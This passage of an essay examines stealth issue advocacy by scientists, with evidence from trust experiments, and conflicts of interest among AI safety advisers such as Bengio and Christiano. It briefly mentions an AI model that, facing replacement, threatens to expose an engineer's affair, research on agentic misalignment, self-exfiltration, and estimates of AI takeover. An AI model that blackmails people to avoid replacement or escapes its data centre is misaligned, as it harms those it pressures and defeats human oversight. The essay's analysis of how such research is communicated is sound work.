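In the 2006 article, Pielke makes a more serious charge against the IPCC as an institution. He argues that its organization, its choice of participants and even its choice of scientific topics reflect a policy orientation, so its neutrality is a pretence. He may be right that none of these choices is neutral, but to show stealth advocacy he would also have to show that the authors favour a particular policy and that readers cannot see the judgements behind it.

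The history of one diagram suggests that readers can sometimes detect value judgements in scientific advice. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* recounts how IPCC authors drew a chart for the 2001 report, known as the "burning embers", whose blurred colours showed their estimates of when different kinds of harm would appear as temperatures rose. They hoped it would help governments decide for themselves what counted as dangerous. A reviewer for the US government thought it came too close to prescribing policy, while others thought it put the danger too late. The IPCC authors admitted that value judgements had gone into it, and some observers praised them for saying so. When a later draft marked the 1.5 and 2 degree targets on the chart, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the lines so that the report would look neutral.

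Another of Mahony's cases is more favourable to Pielke. Many of the scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment met their temperature targets by assuming that the world would burn plants for energy on a huge scale and bury the carbon. Critics said the modellers were telling governments what they wanted to hear, that the targets remained achievable despite years of little effort. The modellers didn't recommend the technology, but it has since appeared in national plans. Few ministers could have found the economic assumptions that put it into the scenarios, so the audience could not see the judgement involved, but it is much less clear whether the modellers wanted the policy.

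Climate scientists who write for the IPCC do not seem to think of themselves as campaigners either. Gundersen interviewed some of them for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* (2020) and, according to the abstract, found that they treat freedom from values as an ideal to aim at. This counts against deliberate concealment but does not rule out inadvertent concealment, and people who believe they have kept their values out may be slow to notice when they haven't.

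Pielke wants the IPCC to set out policy options openly, as its first assessment did. But governments had a legitimate reason for moving that work elsewhere. Mahony reports that several developing countries did not want climate policy worked out mainly in a body dominated by experts from rich countries, and in 1990 a separate UN committee took over the negotiations. On the whole, Pielke has shown that the IPCC cannot be as neutral as it says, which is a reason for it to claim less neutrality, but he has not shown that its reports are disguised advocacy.

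### Judgements nobody can avoid

If letting any value affect one's conclusions made a scientist a stealth advocate, there would be no other kind of scientist. Philosophers call the reason for this the argument from inductive risk. The version that Richard Rudner published in 1953, which came up earlier in connection with the science arbiter, has three premises:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
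2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to be wrong.

It follows that scientists make value judgements in doing science, and not only when they give opinions about it afterwards.

Some arithmetic illustrates the third premise. Let *p* be the probability that an AI model is safe, *A* the harm from wrongly calling it safe, and *B* the harm from wrongly calling it dangerous. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*A* from calling the model safe and *pB* from calling it dangerous. An evaluator who wants to minimize expected harm should therefore call it safe only if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 99% if wrongly calling the model safe is 99 times worse. Two evaluators who both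 put the probability of safety at 95% can then give opposite verdicts without disagreeing about any fact.

In a 2009 passage quoted in *Inductive Risk*, the philosopher Heather Douglas tells scientists to weigh the social and ethical consequences of error when setting burdens of proof. She also limits how values may enter this judgment. Elliott (2011) explains that Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, in which they serve as reasons to accept a claim, from an indirect role, in which they only affect how much evidence to demand. An evaluator may ask for more evidence of safety because an epidemic would be terrible, but she may not conclude that a model is dangerous because she would like a law against it.

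Richard Jeffrey (1956) disputed the first premise, arguing that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave the decision to whoever has to make it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% accepts a claim about the probability, so the same problem arises for that claim. Some judgement therefore remains even when an arbiter gives the minister a range instead of a verdict.

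So an expert who says her verdict contains no values is mistaken, but that does not make her a stealth advocate. Suppose an evaluator demands 99.9% confidence in a model's safety because she wants it kept off the market, then reports only that the model "failed". She meets all three conditions for stealth advocacy. A colleague who chose the same threshold because he worried about epidemics, published it, and had no view about the release would meet none of them. Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe, in *Challenging the Neutrality Myth in Climate Science and Activism*, call value-free science both unattainable and undesirable. Even if they are right, scientists can still show people where values influenced their work.

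### Wording and silence

Framing, the choice of words and emphasis in presenting a fact, can favour a policy without mentioning one. Lackey gives an example from ecology, in which clearing a forest degrades it for spotted owls but improves it for black-tailed deer. A scientist who simply calls the forest "degraded" has favoured the owls. Lackey recommends words such as "change" and "decrease" instead. He objects even more to "ecosystem health", because people take "healthy" to mean good, although somebody could call either a malarial swamp or the rice field that replaces it healthy.

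AI researchers face similar choices. In the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a 2025 forum post, a Google DeepMind researcher says that using "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center" makes it harder for a journalist to write a hostile story. Both phrases describe the same behaviour, but the first sounds technical and the second dramatic. No wording is perfectly neutral, and the choice only becomes part of stealth advocacy when a speaker makes it to push a policy and lets the audience think that the resulting alarm or calm came from the data.

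Strategic reticence means asking for less than you think necessary, usually because you expect the smaller request to be granted. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe describe the reasoning that leads people in AI safety to do this. These people would like companies to stop working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They think a halt is infeasible, so they back a milder policy and keep quiet about the halt in case it makes them look extreme. The milder policy in this case was "responsible scaling", under which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models improve. Leahy and Gabe call this reticence lying, because it predictably leaves people with false beliefs about what the experts think.

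One reader replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, unless she denies wanting $20. This seems right about the campaigning, but her silence about $20 could still mislead, because a legislator who hears twenty experts ask for $15 may reasonably conclude that experts think $15 is enough. The head of the French think tank CeSIA gives an example in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. About ten civil society organizations, most of which had signed a call for international limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would ignore the whole letter. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

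Reticence and stealth advocacy both leave the audience knowing less than it should. A reticent expert asks openly for a policy but conceals how much more she wants, while a stealth advocate conceals that her argument depends on values.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a nonprofit that wants a licensing law tries to alarm legislators by showing a committee a staged scene in which an AI model, facing replacement, threatens to expose an engineer's affair. Whether this is stealth issue advocacy depends on what the nonprofit's staff say. If they present the scene as a plain report of how AI behaves, it is stealth advocacy, because they are presenting it as science alone and legislators cannot see the judgement that behaviour in a staged scene is worrying enough to justify a law. If they explain how they built the scene, how often the model made the threat and what law they want, the demonstration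 is open advocacy, however frightening it is.

CeSIA's head shows policymakers a paper on "agentic misalignment" in every presentation because he considers it the best demonstration that leading models could be dangerously misaligned. His motive is not hidden, because he has published it. Researchers who expect a danger are often the ones who look for it, so a motive to alarm people does not make an experiment wrong. It is, however, a reason to ask for the transcripts and the attempts that produced nothing. Leaving those out would be worse than stealth advocacy because it would misstate the evidence.

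A paper that recommends a law on its last page is usually open advocacy, because readers can see which policy it favours. It becomes stealth advocacy when the recommendation begins "these results show that governments must", because that wording hides the judgement about costs and risks that leads from the results to the law. Pielke (2023) finds stealth advocacy in the phrase "just follow the science". People who use that phrase are usually open about the policy they want, but they hide the fact that someone could accept the science and choose differently. Adding a sentence on how the costs and risks were weighed could fix the paper.

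**"Science cannot guarantee safety."** This is true of AI models, bridges and aspirin. An expert who says it because a minister asked for a guarantee, and who has no preferred policy, meets none of the three conditions for stealth issue advocacy. An expert who wants a ban and offers the sentence as the reason for it meets all three. His argument depends on the unstated premise that nobody should release a product without a guarantee. Adler makes the same point about the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against serious threats before the evidence is complete. He regards it as a policy for handling uncertainty, which science can inform but cannot justify on its own.

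A researcher who privately wants a halt to AI development but publicly asks only for transparency is practicing strategic reticence. She is openly asking for a law, so she is not presenting her message as science alone. It would become stealth issue advocacy if she told a minister that the evidence supports transparency rules and nothing stronger, because she would be passing off a guess about what is politically possible as a scientific conclusion. If the minister asked whether she thinks transparency is enough, saying yes would be a lie.

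### Whether researchers should say what they want

People who work on AI safety disagree sharply about the researcher in this last case. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau address people who joined AI companies to make the technology safer and who think the race between those companies could end in human extinction. They argue that anyone in this group who would prefer a ban on AGI to the present course should say so publicly. A supportive commenter who had written a book arguing for a global halt reported that elected officials notice when researchers never say they would rather everyone stopped, and take it as a sign that the danger is not serious.

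The DeepMind researcher disagreed with nearly all of this. He did not think a ban was politically achievable or that alignment was hopeless. He expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to reduce his influence inside the company, where he thought he could do more good, and he suggested that people who want to change a company's culture start with an internal memo. He also asked his critics to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis". A reader of Leahy and Gabe's post similarly worried that a norm of declaring support for a halt would lead people to treat honest disagreement as secret dishonesty. This is a good objection to demanding one particular statement from everybody, but not to asking people to state whatever view they hold.

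Others worry about how advocacy affects the experts who engage in it. Thomas Mills, whom Pielke quotes in the 2006 article, says that one person cannot credibly supply scientific information and advocate a position at the same time, and calls this an inherent conflict of interest. The scientists who judged the *Climate Research* paper in line with their views on Kyoto are an example of this conflict. Pielke draws another warning from the Iraq war. According to Adler, he argues that once the US government had committed to acting against possible threats, its need for certainty turned intelligence into a form of advocacy.

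This fear applies more to some proposals than to others. An organization that judged its research by whether it changed minds, the standard that CeSIA's head recommends for governance work, would give staff a reason to prefer findings that change people's minds and lose interest in those that reassure them. Stating a view once, when it is relevant, carries less of this risk, but still some, because people find it harder to change their minds after committing themselves in public. But a view that a researcher keeps private can still affect her work, and her readers won't know to check for its influence.

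### False calm

Reassurance can also be stealth advocacy. An adviser who opposes a testing rule may tell a minister that there is no evidence of AI causing a catastrophe, so a rule would be premature. The claim about evidence is factual, but the conclusion also depends on a judgement that needless regulation is worse than a late response to a real danger. The adviser has presented the conclusion as though it followed from the evidence alone. Adler reports the same habit among opponents of the Kyoto Protocol, who stressed the uncertainty of climate forecasts when, in Pielke's view, they really objected to the cost.

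The commenter who advocates a halt made a broader accusation. He thought people who listen to company researchers on podcasts hear "lots of cheerful optimism" and come away believing that scientists have the problem under control. The DeepMind researcher conceded part of this, saying that company communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts and that he avoids some topics in media appearances. He thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. Many listeners will not make that allowance, though a minister's staff may well. Even so, a researcher who avoids a topic becomes a stealth advocate only if he uses listeners' calm to argue against a policy.

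A reader of Leahy and Gabe's post makes a similar complaint about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When another witness objected that Altman had not stated his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The reader calls this a lie of omission. The answer was milder than the statement the senator had quoted, but Altman was not claiming to report science, so it is closer to reticence.

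Scientific bodies can mislead through caution even when they aren't promoting a policy. Mahony cites research finding that the IPCC tends to "err on the side of least drama", and describes how its fourth assessment left out some extreme but very uncertain projections of sea-level rise that people planning coastal cities would have wanted to see. In 2025, Connor Leahy accused an update to the *International AI Safety Report* of the same fault because it did not discuss superintelligence or extinction. CeSIA's head treats the omission as self-censorship, but it could also result from a large group of experts publishing only what its members can agree on. Mahony also reports the more radical view that staying neutral is itself an exercise of power, because it quietly supports existing arrangements. Neutrality sometimes does have that effect, but if every silence counted as advocacy, the term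 would no longer describe something scientists could avoid.

A minister can ask any expert, whether reassuring or alarming, how likely the harm would have to be before the expert changed their advice. To answer, the expert has to state the value judgement behind the advice, and the minister can then decide whether she shares it.

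## Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Many scientists keep quiet about policy because they expect the public to stop trusting experts who take sides. Researchers have tested this by showing similar groups the same scientist, who makes a policy demand in one version and not in the other. They usually ask how competent, honest and caring the scientist seems, and combine the answers into a credibility score. The score measures how people see the scientist rather than the evidence, but a low score would still be a problem for a scientist who advises policymakers.

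### What people say they want

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had a low average. People rated scientists highest for competence (4.02) and lowest for openness to other people's views (3.33).

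The survey also asked what part scientists should play in policymaking. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter chose the midpoint on questions like these, so roughly half favoured advocacy. That is more tolerance than many scientists expect, but it does not show strong public demand for advocacy.

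Approval of scientists' involvement in policy was also uneven. It was much higher among people who already trusted scientists, and lower among conservatives and people on the right. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. Cologna and colleagues also asked about advocacy without naming a policy, and people can support advocacy in general yet resent a scientist who advocates a policy they oppose. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how advocacy affects trust.

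### Urging a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. They showed over 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post, as one of them recounts in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*. The post had six versions, ranging from reporting a finding to urging a specific policy. Participants rated Wilson on nine qualities, three each for competence, integrity and goodwill. In five of the six versions, neither Wilson nor his colleagues lost credibility, according to the publisher's announcement, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. PsyPost reported that Wilson's rating fell only when he endorsed building more nuclear power plants.

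He may have lost credibility because readers disliked nuclear power, or because they thought a climate scientist had no business recommending reactors. A single unpopular proposal cannot show which. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), by a team that included several of the same researchers, therefore varied the topic and the proposal. The researchers gave 2,453 American adults an opinion article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. Another added a mild law, such as requiring restaurants to post signs about hand-washing, and a third added a stricter one, such as compulsory annual flu shots for all Americans. The table shows how each law changed Wilson's credibility, on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with the version that only described the danger. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

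| Topic | How controversial a separate group found the stricter law (1 to 5) | Effect of urging the stricter law | Effect of urging the milder law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 4.10 | −0.38* | +0.22 |
| Climate change | 3.82 | +0.01 | +0.29* |
| Marijuana | 3.50 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Severe weather | 3.17 | +0.26* | +0.28* |

Wilson was rated lower the more controversial the stricter law was. Four topics are too few to establish a rule, and the flu law was also unusual because it would have required every participant to get a shot. The drop in Wilson's rating over flu was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. A programming error gave participants eight buttons labelled from 1 to 7, but all the groups saw the same buttons, so it probably had little effect on the comparisons.

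A more recent experiment, *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), compared two of Pielke's roles directly. In it, 996 Dutch adults read an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In the science arbiter version he explained the effects on city temperatures, and in the issue advocate version he also told readers to get rid of their tiles and said the government should do more to make gardens greener. Readers rated the advocate slightly more credible, though every group's average was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. The advocate had also mentioned tearing up his own tiles, and readers found his version more personal, so they may have been responding to his warmth rather than his advocacy.

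Readers who worried little about climate change tended to rate the advocate lower than the arbiter, while those who worried a lot rated the advocate higher. The effect was small, but a law to license AI developers could well divide readers more than garden tiles did.

### Joining a protest

Some scientists go further and march. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 American adults an account of a climate protest, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions an invented environmental scientist endorsed the protest, in others the scientist took part, and in the rest no scientist appeared. Taking part did not make the scientist less credible than endorsing did, and environmental scientists in general did not lose credibility either. But as Thürmer and colleagues point out, nobody read about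 a scientist who stayed out of the protest, so the experiment cannot show how getting involved at all affects a scientist's credibility.

Thürmer and colleagues compared how people judge scientists who engage in activism and scientists who don't. In their first study, 491 Americans each read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who gave public lectures and one who also attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The researchers put the effect at 0.15 on a standardized scale where 0.2 counts as small. In the second study, 636 people compared a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. The activist again seemed less competent and more hypocritical, and participants also trusted the activist's field less.

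These losses of trust may be real, but the design probably made them easier to detect, because participants read two profiles in a row and could compare them. A minister usually meets one adviser at a time. The activist in the first study also wrote that her research was closely aligned with her politics and that she saw no strong divide between the two. Readers may have trusted her less because of that statement rather than because she attended rallies, and they might have rated her higher if she had kept her politics out of her research.

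Thürmer and colleagues also describe a survey taken immediately before and after the 2017 March for Science rallies. Afterward, liberals thought better of scientists and conservatives thought worse of them.

### Taking a party's side

Before the 2020 US presidential election, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect of learning about the endorsement. The study recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

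Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. The first drop would move someone from the middle of the sample to roughly the bottom fifth. Biden supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge rose by only 0.11 standard deviations, and their view of its impartiality barely changed.

Zhang also tested behaviour by offering participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, just as Delta was spreading in the United States. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the visual design asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement may therefore have led some of them to turn down information about their own health. It also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American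 scientists generally, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, but did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

*When scientific journals take sides during an election*, an article by other researchers in The Conversation, likewise reported that such endorsements reduced trust in science, most of all among conservatives. But the summary that Zhang's participants read also criticized Trump's handling of the pandemic. Trump supporters might have reacted similarly to the criticism alone, and Zhang lists this among the questions for later research. He also measured reactions only once, immediately after participants read the summary, so it is unknown how long the distrust lasted.

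### Where the cost comes from

In these experiments, scientists who urged a policy usually lost little or no trust on average, and sometimes gained some. They lost more when the policy was controversial, and the largest loss came when a journal backed a candidate and the reader supported the other one. Zhang uses a scale of advocacy proposed by the climate scientist Simon Donner to explain the difference from Kotcher's results. On that scale, telling people how to vote in order to get a policy is stronger advocacy than supporting the policy itself.

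Another explanation is that people distrust experts who disagree with them, and endorsing a party means disagreeing with half the country. Advocating compulsory flu shots would then have a similar effect on people who object to them. The split over garden tiles fits this explanation. But Dablander and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a scientist's advocacy had much the same effect on credibility whatever party the reader supported. None of the experiments described here kept the scientist the same while varying both the policy and the party, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

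The effect of advocacy on trust also depends on what people expect. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who first led people to believe that climate scientists want either to inform the public or to persuade it. A persuasive message then lowered trust among people expecting information but raised it among people expecting persuasion. Similarly, Zhang found that Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure the journal had made one.

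This seems to favour advocates who are open about their advocacy, as Pielke recommends. But two experiments in *Values in environmental research* (2017) suggest that scientists who publicly acknowledge their values may lose credibility. The result depended partly on whether the reader shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them. Scientists may still owe the public this honesty, but they should not expect it to earn them trust.

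None of these researchers tested hidden advocacy that the audience discovers later. Pielke's claim that stealth advocacy politicizes science is about such cases and what opponents do over the following years, so a scientist keeping her credibility after openly asking for a law is not evidence against it.

Officials may also react differently from the public. They may not mind an adviser's politics if her earlier claims have proved reliable, like the congressional staff directors who went to their favourite lobbyists for scientific advice. Or they may mind more, because a minister has to defend the advice to an opposition that will look for reasons to dismiss it. An average score hides this problem, since the least trusting people in the audience may be the ones whose votes the minister needs.

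*Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?* (2025), based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that other scientists will doubt one's objectivity. The experiments above measured only public trust. But governments often choose advisers by their standing among other scientists, so a researcher could keep the public's trust and still lose her place on an advisory panel.

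Lost trust may also be hard to win back. In April 2026, *Preregistration* (2026), a plan to test 20 ways of strengthening trust in climate scientists, stated that there was little evidence on how to do it.

The benefits of speaking out look modest as well. The Dutch advocate did not persuade more people to change their gardens, the protesting scientist did not reduce support for drilling, and *Nature* did not change opinions of Biden or Trump. One article may be too little to change anyone's mind, but it may also be too little to affect trust.

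### What this means for AI researchers

None of these experiments featured an AI researcher. The closest evidence comes from American surveys from 2023 to 2025. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (2025), by Dror Walter and colleagues, reports that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because of a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted people's views of AI scientists much less well than their views of the other two groups. Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet".

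The largest losses in the experiments came from party conflict, which might reassure AI safety researchers. But the survey questions referred to "scientists working on artificial intelligence", which includes both people who build AI systems and people who warn about them. Someone who thinks AI is out of control may distrust the builders and welcome the warnings, or may distrust anyone who works in the field. A low score for the whole group could reflect either attitude.

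The climate experiments are also an imperfect guide because the public has argued about climate policy for decades. Many people have no settled view about testing AI models, so an expert's proposal may not seem controversial to them. That could change quickly if a political party adopted the proposal or attacked its supporters.

### An experiment that would help

A better test would use real AI safety researchers and real officials. Several researchers would agree to sign the same one-page summary of evidence on whether AI models help novices make biological weapons. All of them would have publicly supported compulsory testing of AI models, and some would also have called for a halt to AI development or endorsed a political candidate. Each participant would read the summary under one researcher's name, with a short biography. Chance would decide which true facts the biography included:

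- only the researcher's qualifications;
- support for compulsory testing;
- a call for a halt, if the researcher had made one;
- endorsement of a candidate, if the researcher had made one.

To imitate the discovery of stealth advocacy, another group would read the biography with qualifications only, then learn a week later that the researcher had been campaigning for a testing law all along. Half of each group would read a summary of alarming results and half a summary of reassuring ones, both accurate, because people may believe an advocate more readily when her findings go against her cause.

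The main outcome should be whether participants use the evidence, rather than whether they like the researcher. Participants would estimate the risk before and after reading the summary, and the experimenters would measure how far the estimates moved towards the summary's figure. The experimenters would measure this again after the late disclosure and three months later. Participants could also ask for the full report, much as participants in Zhang's study could ask for an article.

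The experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.15 in Thürmer and colleagues' first study. That is feasible with the public, but recruiting thousands of officials is not. With 100 officials in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4. It would probably detect a loss as large as Trump supporters' loss of trust in *Nature*, but miss most smaller losses.

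If officials learned as much from open supporters of testing as from researchers whose views they did not know, AI safety researchers would have little reason to keep quiet about testing for fear of losing influence. If endorsing candidates was the only thing that did damage, researchers could argue for laws and stay out of elections. If officials who learned of the campaign late went back to their original estimates, while those who had known from the start did not, Pielke would have good evidence that the concealment did the harm.

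## Prior public warnings as a conflict of interest

Some critics would not wait to find out how officials react to a researcher who has campaigned. They think such a researcher should not have an official post in the first place. Their argument has four steps:

1. Someone who has publicly urged a policy has a stake in evidence that supports it.
2. The stake biases her judgement, or seems to.
3. Audiences therefore discount her advice.
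4. So she should not hold a post that a government presents as neutral.

A conflict of interest is an interest or commitment that could bias an official judgement, or reasonably appear to, whether or not it does. The term covers very different situations. An adviser may stand to gain money, may have publicly committed herself to a view (an intellectual commitment), or may hold two posts with conflicting duties, such as advising a research fund while running an organization that applies to it. A government can require her to sell shares or give up a post, but it cannot make her stop believing something, and she needs some views on AI to be useful as an adviser.

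### Whether a conviction is a stake

Researchers are supposed to reach conclusions. A researcher who studies the evidence, becomes alarmed and says so does not acquire an interest the way a shareholder does. Nobody would bar a cardiologist from reviewing research on smoking because he had told the public to quit. If reaching a conclusion from the evidence were a conflict of interest, experts would become less fit to advise as they learned more.

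A researcher who has publicly warned about a danger from AI could lose her reputation, and perhaps her funding, if she turns out to be wrong, since both now depend partly on the danger being real. A shareholder in an AI company faces a similar loss, usually a larger one, if the danger is found to be real. The researcher also has a reason to hope she is wrong, since she would have to live through the catastrophe if she were right.

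What she signed also matters. The 2023 pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute organized, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The laboratories carried on, and GPT-4 is now long out of date, so a signatory who joins an advisory body today has no current proposal to defend. She still has a stake in the claim that advanced AI could be very dangerous, and an assessment of AI risks is largely about whether that is true. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form.

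The evidence that such a stake biases people is suggestive at best. When scientists' judgments of the *Climate Research* paper matched their positions on the Kyoto Protocol, their politics may have shaped how they read the paper. But they may have supported the treaty because they had already weighed this kind of evidence, in which case the match shows only that they were consistent. Outsiders usually cannot tell which explanation is right, and the scientists look biased either way.

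People who have publicly dismissed the risk are as firmly committed to a position as those who have warned about it. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Bengio and Hinton have warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has publicly ridiculed the idea. A rule against prior commitment would exclude all three. If a government applied the rule only to people who gave warnings, it would treat LeCun as neutral even though he has also taken a public position.

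If a government excluded researchers who had publicly warned about AI, the remaining candidates would have other problems. Some would know little about AI, and others would work for AI companies, which may vet what they publish. Some would also hold strong views that they had kept private. The exclusion would encourage stealth advocacy by giving ambitious researchers a reason to hide their policy preferences.

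The trust experiments described above give little support to the third premise, though none of them tested AI researchers or officials. A minister who predicts that the public will ignore a signatory therefore has little evidence for that prediction.

Even if the first three premises held, the conclusion would also require that nothing short of exclusion would work. Whether it would depends a good deal on the post. An adviser who answers questions about laboratory results has few chances to let her views affect the outcome, far fewer than one who chooses who will write a report.

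### Yoshua Bengio's posts

Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023, and that November the British government chose him to chair what became the *International AI Safety Report*. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) lists his other posts. In July 2025 he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds alignment research. He sits on the scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act, chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and has co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI since March 2026. He also founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and LawZero, a nonprofit, both of which have received British public money.

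Mila's largest contract was for the 2026 edition of the report. In April 2025 the government announced that it would pay the institute £720,000 without inviting other bids. In the contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), officials said they wanted the report's writers to be accountable to Bengio as chair and thought that hiring them through his institute would create a direct link. They also cited Mila's concentration of deep learning researchers. The money was to pay for technical specialists, designers and proofreaders, and the notice mentions no fee for Bengio. The department's award notice the following month confirmed the price and an end date of 31 March 2026.

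Mila had already received £200,000 for the first report, according to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a notice from the government's purchasing staff. The staff held no competition for that contract either, saying that only Mila could supply the services "owing to technical reasons".

The 2025 notice calls Bengio Mila's director, while Mila describes him as its founder and scientific advisor. The difference matters a little, because a director would normally have more control over the institute's money. According to the notice, Bengio as chair also determines the report's final scope, selects its writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting, and leads its promotion to policymakers and the media.

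British procurement law requires officials to assess conflicts of interest before awarding such a contract. They confirmed in the notice that they had done so but did not publish the assessment. According to Kahl, a member of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, asked whether the government would release it, or at least a summary. A minister replied that the law required only confirmation that an assessment existed, and that officials had given that confirmation. The minister did not say whether a summary would follow. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials considered only the contract or also Bengio's other posts and his public views.

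The Alignment Project raises a more direct question about conflicting roles. The UK government named Bengio to the project's advisory board in its launch announcement. The AI Security Institute, the government body that runs the programme, values the fund at more than £27 million and lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic among its backers, along with governments and philanthropies. The institute received more than 800 applications for the first round and funded 60 projects, including one at LawZero to develop "Scientist AI", a system meant to be safe by design.

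In October 2026 a second question in the Lords concerned the board's part in funding decisions, its members' declared interests, any recusals, and how much LawZero had received. According to Kahl, the minister answered that LawZero had a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads. This is less than 3% of the fund, and it goes to the organization rather than to Bengio. The minister added that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The minister did not address declarations or recusals, so the answer does not establish whether board members declared their interests and stepped aside where necessary, though they may well have.

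Keeping the board out of grant selection addresses the most obvious danger, but board members may still have helped decide what kinds of research the programme would fund. Applications opened on 30 July 2025, the day the fund launched, according to the AI Security Institute's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*. The board could therefore have influenced the first call only if officials had consulted its members beforehand, and Kahl could not establish whether they had.

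The institute was also in an awkward position because it hosts the report's secretariat and was relying on Bengio as chair while it assessed an application from his nonprofit. The call also gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to improve their proposals with a sponsor. Different staff may have handled the report and the grants, but a rule that covers only the advisory board does not address the institute's own relationship with an applicant.

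Other board members have ties too. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the computer scientist Zico Kolter is also on the board of OpenAI, one of the programme's backers.

The record gives reason to question the institutions that made these appointments and awards, but it does not show misconduct by Bengio, and Kahl says he alleges none. The government announced the LawZero project openly and described the nonprofit as Bengio's. Kahl objects that each office checks only its own decision. Procurement staff look at a contract and grant reviewers look at applications, but nobody has shown that anyone examined how the posts affect one another.

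Very little of this has to do with the pause letter, since a chair who had never issued a public warning would face the same questions about Mila and LawZero. Bengio's convictions matter most when he uses his powers over the report's scope and writers, because someone who is sure of a danger may, without meaning to bias the result, choose colleagues who share that view. They also matter when he presents the findings. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said at the launch of the 2026 edition that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". That is a factual claim and may be right, but a listener who remembers the letter will wonder whether he is speaking as chair or as a campaigner.

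### Paul Christiano's appointment

In the best-known American case, critics objected mainly to a researcher's beliefs and associations. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some staff and scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute, had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety the following month. Anonymous accounts cannot establish how many people objected, so the report is better evidence that some staff had this worry than that most did.

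In a 2023 public post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and described his figures as best guesses. The post made a forecast without recommending a policy, so the first premise barely applies to it, although forecasters do have an interest in being right. Christiano was also unusually well qualified, having helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. Most chatbots now depend on this method.

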